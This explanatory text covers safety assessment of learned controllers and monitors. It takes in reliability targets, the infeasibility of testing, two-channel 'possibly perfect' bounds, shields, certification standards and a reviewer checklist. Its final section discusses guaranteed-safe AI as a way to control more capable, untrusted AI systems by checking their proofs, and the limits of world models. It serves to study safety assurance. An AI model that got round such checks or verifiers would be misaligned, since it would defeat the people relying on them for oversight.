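A monitor and its fallback will sometimes fail, so someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. For airliners, the best-known limit is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where such a number can come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each way gives about one catastrophe in the life of the fleet.

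*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the aviation requirement traditionally left software faults out of the calculation. The paper argues that software should not be exempt when engineers put numbers on every other risk. But it is difficult to show that a particular program meets such a number.

### Why testing is not enough

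Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a test so long that a controller with exactly this rate would pass it only 1% of the time:

e^(−10⁻⁹·t) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

This is about 525,000 years. Even a thousand copies would have to run continuously for 525 years without a failure, in conditions that match real use.

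Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the trend. But each successive bug tends to cause failures less often than the one before. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

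Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. If an observer with no prior opinion has seen t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can be 99% sure that the next ten hours will be failure-free, but the chance of a further billion failure-free hours is only one in a million. A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance. If all eight systems produced by a development method have succeeded, a similar calculation gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too.

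Testing can support more modest claims. For a system that acts only when something calls on it, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers count demands instead of hours. About 46,000 realistic demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider that rate roughly the limit of what such tests can show.

A proof covers cases that no test will reach, but it does not provide a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini saw two obstacles to using a proof as evidence. It may contain a mistake, in which case nobody knows whether the true failure rate is high or low. The more fundamental problem, they thought, is that even a flawless proof applies only to a model.

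### The probability that a channel is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use a proof in a calculation of risk. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers could plausibly claim that it contains no design faults.

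Two ordinary channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 can fail together on more than one demand in a million, the figure obtained by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands. That is one in 10,000, or 100 times the multiplied rate.

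The calculation changes if one channel may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in any way that matters, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The argument then has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
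3. B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, so a failure of A on one particular demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect.
4. The pair therefore fails on a random demand with a probability of at most p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁶. This bound holds even if some demands are hard for both A and B, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

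Nobody can measure p_B directly, so its value is a judgement. A p_B of 10⁻³ means that if 1,000 teams built and verified such a channel with equal care, on average one would leave a fault in it. A proof is among the strongest reasons for choosing a small number, but Littlewood and Rushby distinguish "has a valid proof" from "is perfect", because the specification may be wrong. The car program that always accelerates has a p_B of 1, even though it has a valid proof of a weakened contract. For channels with thorough verification, Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴.

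The bound of 10⁻⁶ holds under these conditions:

- Either channel can bring the plant to a safe state without the other.
- "Failure" refers to the safety requirement that really matters, even if the engineers wrote down a different one.
- No shared sensor, power supply or misunderstanding can defeat both channels at once.
- The assessors' doubts about one channel are independent of their doubts about the other.
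- The assessors account for hardware breakdowns separately.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If A fails in testing because its developers misread the requirements, the assessors should also lose some confidence in B, because B's developers may have read the same document.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for such common causes with one more number, C, the probability that something defeats both channels. The bound becomes

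C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

British guidance for nuclear plants recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵. With this value for C, the bound in the example rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If further verification makes channel B ten times less likely to be imperfect, the bound falls only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers would then do better to look for weaknesses the channels share than to improve the proof.

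These figures are per demand, so an assessor multiplies them by the number of demands per hour to get a rate per hour. With a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the pair meets the target of 10⁻⁹ only if demands come less often than once in 11,000 hours.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer a way to avoid the fourth condition. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸, even if their doubts are related, though this leaves a doubt of up to 15%.

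### When a shield counts as a second channel

A neural network with a shield resembles this arrangement, with the network as channel A and the shield as channel B. In the pendulum experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the network alone failed in 41 of 1,000 runs. If their shield had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and the other conditions held, the bound would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per run.

A shield can come close to meeting the conditions if it has its own sensors and computer, its fallback works without the main controller, and its model covers everything that can happen to the plant in service. A drone's parachute could qualify if it had its own altimeter and processor.

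Both channels can fail if they rely on the same wrong model. Suppose the braking car's shield assumes that full braking always gives 6 m/s². The shield is perfect only if it never fails during the car's working life, so if the car will ever be on a wet road while driving at the limit the shield allows, the shield is certainly imperfect. Then p_B is 1, and the bound equals the network's failure probability. The estimate of that probability may also be too low if the engineers measured it in a simulator that assumes the same dry road. The proof about the shield is still valid, but it does not lower the bound.

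A shared assumption can disable an independent check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The aircraft had two computers for controlling the pumps between the tanks, and used whichever was rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the warning system used its signals only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the requirements for the control system and the warning system shared the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer. They conclude that a monitor should check properties from the safety case for the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel each tank holds, because checking each component against its own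 requirements would probably miss such errors.

A shield can also cause harm by acting when it should not, for example by braking hard on an empty motorway. In most designs every command passes through the shield, so a faulty shield can replace a good action with a bad one. The bound above covers only failures to act, so an assessor has to estimate this risk separately.

### What the standards ask for

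Most certification standards do not require a failure probability for software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for planning, reviewing and testing that are stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. Developers must trace every function to a written requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that certification covers equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that such processes are best understood as gathering evidence that the software may be perfect.

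DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use formal proof. The method must be sound, its notation must have an exact meaning, and the developers must justify its assumptions. A proof can then replace some reviews and tests. The developers must still test the program on the computer that will run it, where errors in timing and connecting code tend to appear.

A distilled decision tree is ordinary code, so DO-178C can in principle apply to it, but the requirement to trace code to requirements is harder to meet. An engineer can explain why a hand-written program brakes at a certain distance, but training doesn't produce a reason for the threshold in node 1,204 of a tree. A proof that the whole tree satisfies a safety requirement would help, although a certification authority might still ask what each branch is for.

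IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels. The highest, SIL 4, corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour in continuous operation. The standard's tables of recommended techniques include formal proof. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Using a recommended technique is evidence of care, but it does not show that a program meets the target failure rate.

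ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, for example because low sun blinds a camera or a braking rule assumes a dry road. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards by changing the design or limiting where the vehicle may drive, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. A closed-loop proof cannot show how many hazardous situations lie outside its model, so a developer with a complete proof still has to search for them.

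The first joint aviation standard for machine learning is still unfinished. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it through a joint committee formed in 2019, and it has a number from each, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). One version of its working-group page, *WG-114*, gave a target publication date of the end of 2025. Slides by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave a later target of June 2026, and another version of the page gives 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development.

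Regulators are also working on their own guidance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI to the techniques it covers. Both are relevant here because many of the controllers in earlier sections came from reinforcement learning and ended up as symbolic programs. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. For now, a manufacturer with a verified learned controller has to agree with the regulator on how much the proof adds to the claim of safety.

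### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with seven questions, one for each part of a safety claim. The table applies them to VeriPhy, the wheeled robot with a chain of proofs from its model to its machine code. The claim is that the robot never runs into an obstacle.

| Question | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|
| Program: does the theorem cover exactly what runs on the machine? | It covers the wrapper's machine code. The controller inside may make any mistake except overwriting the wrapper's memory. |
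| Model: which behaviour does the proof assume, and has anyone measured it? | The speed is at most 25 cm/s, the robot decides at least every 0.22 s, distance readings are exact, and the required distance leaves no room for braking. |
| Property: could a useless or dangerous machine satisfy it? | A robot that never moves would satisfy it. |
| Initial set: does it contain every real start, including restarts? | The tests started 75 cm from the obstacle, far more than the 5.5 cm the robot needs. Other starts need a check. |
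| Horizon: how long does the guarantee last, and what ends it? | It has no time limit, but it ends when the observed motion does not fit the model. |
| Tool: what must be correct for "proved" to be true? | The cores of two theorem provers, an arithmetic solver and some definitions that people translated by hand. |
| Deployment: do the assumptions hold on the real machine? | The sensor can be wrong by 3 cm, and a cycle takes between 0.18 and 0.22 s. |

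The answers about the program are unusually strong. Many published controllers run into a problem at the first question. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, inferred the safety of drone networks from proofs about decision trees.

The weak points are in the model and the deployment. If the sensor reads 5.5 cm when the true distance is 2.5 cm, the wrapper lets the robot drive on, and the robot can cover 5.5 cm before the next decision. The slowest measured cycle is as long as the proof allows, which leaves no margin. In the tests, the robot travelled about 2 cm after the wrapper intervened, but the safe-distance formula does not include a stopping distance.

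A reviewer could therefore accept that the wrapper does what the model requires, but ask for a new proof before accepting that the robot is safe. With a sensor error of 3 cm, a longest cycle of 0.25 s and a stopping distance of 2 cm, the robot would need a reading of at least 3 + 6.25 + 2 = 11.25 cm to keep driving. This change reduces the robot's free space by less than 6 cm. The reviewer would still need to check whether the values for sensor error, cycle time and stopping distance are large enough.

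Such a review is much easier if the designers prepared for it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems whose design suits formal methods. A small wrapper around an unverified controller is one such design.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems far more general than a controller. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control machines more intelligent than people, because no machine can do what is mathematically impossible. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a small, simple program can check one. People could therefore let a powerful but untrusted AI system write programs and proofs, and run only the programs whose proofs pass. Tegmark and Omohundro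 also hope to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that tools can verify, which would be distillation on a much larger scale.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the model. These correspond to the model, the property and the proof for the braking car. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

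Andrew Dickson replied to such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that people can prove things about programs, but doubts that they will obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. A proof that an AI system's advice on a new drug harms nobody would need a model of the human body that biologists do not have, and measurements of each patient that no doctor could make. A guarantee for a physical device would also require someone to keep inspecting it, because its owner could alter it after the proof.

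Dalrymple and colleagues' framework offers a partial answer, since it does not require exact predictions. A model can allow a range of outcomes, such as any braking rate between 3 and 6 m/s² for a car. This works if the range is narrow enough that some useful action is safe in every case. It fails if the car's model allows pedestrians to do anything, and people can react to an AI system's advice in far more ways than pedestrians can move.

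Littlewood and Rushby's formula suggests that if reviewers see a 1% chance that the world model leaves out an important danger, they cannot put the risk of a serious failure much below 1%, however good the proof is. Adding a second AI system as a safeguard does not help if both rely on the same world model.

The argument about checking proofs has held up better, since language models already generate barrier certificates that a separate checker accepts or rejects. But even the vericoding benchmark, whose problems were far simpler to specify than harm, contained faulty specifications.

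Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. One proposed application was balancing an electricity grid. A grid is a more promising candidate for a proof than a general assistant because engineers can measure its voltages and frequencies, know the equations that connect them, and already have written limits for both.
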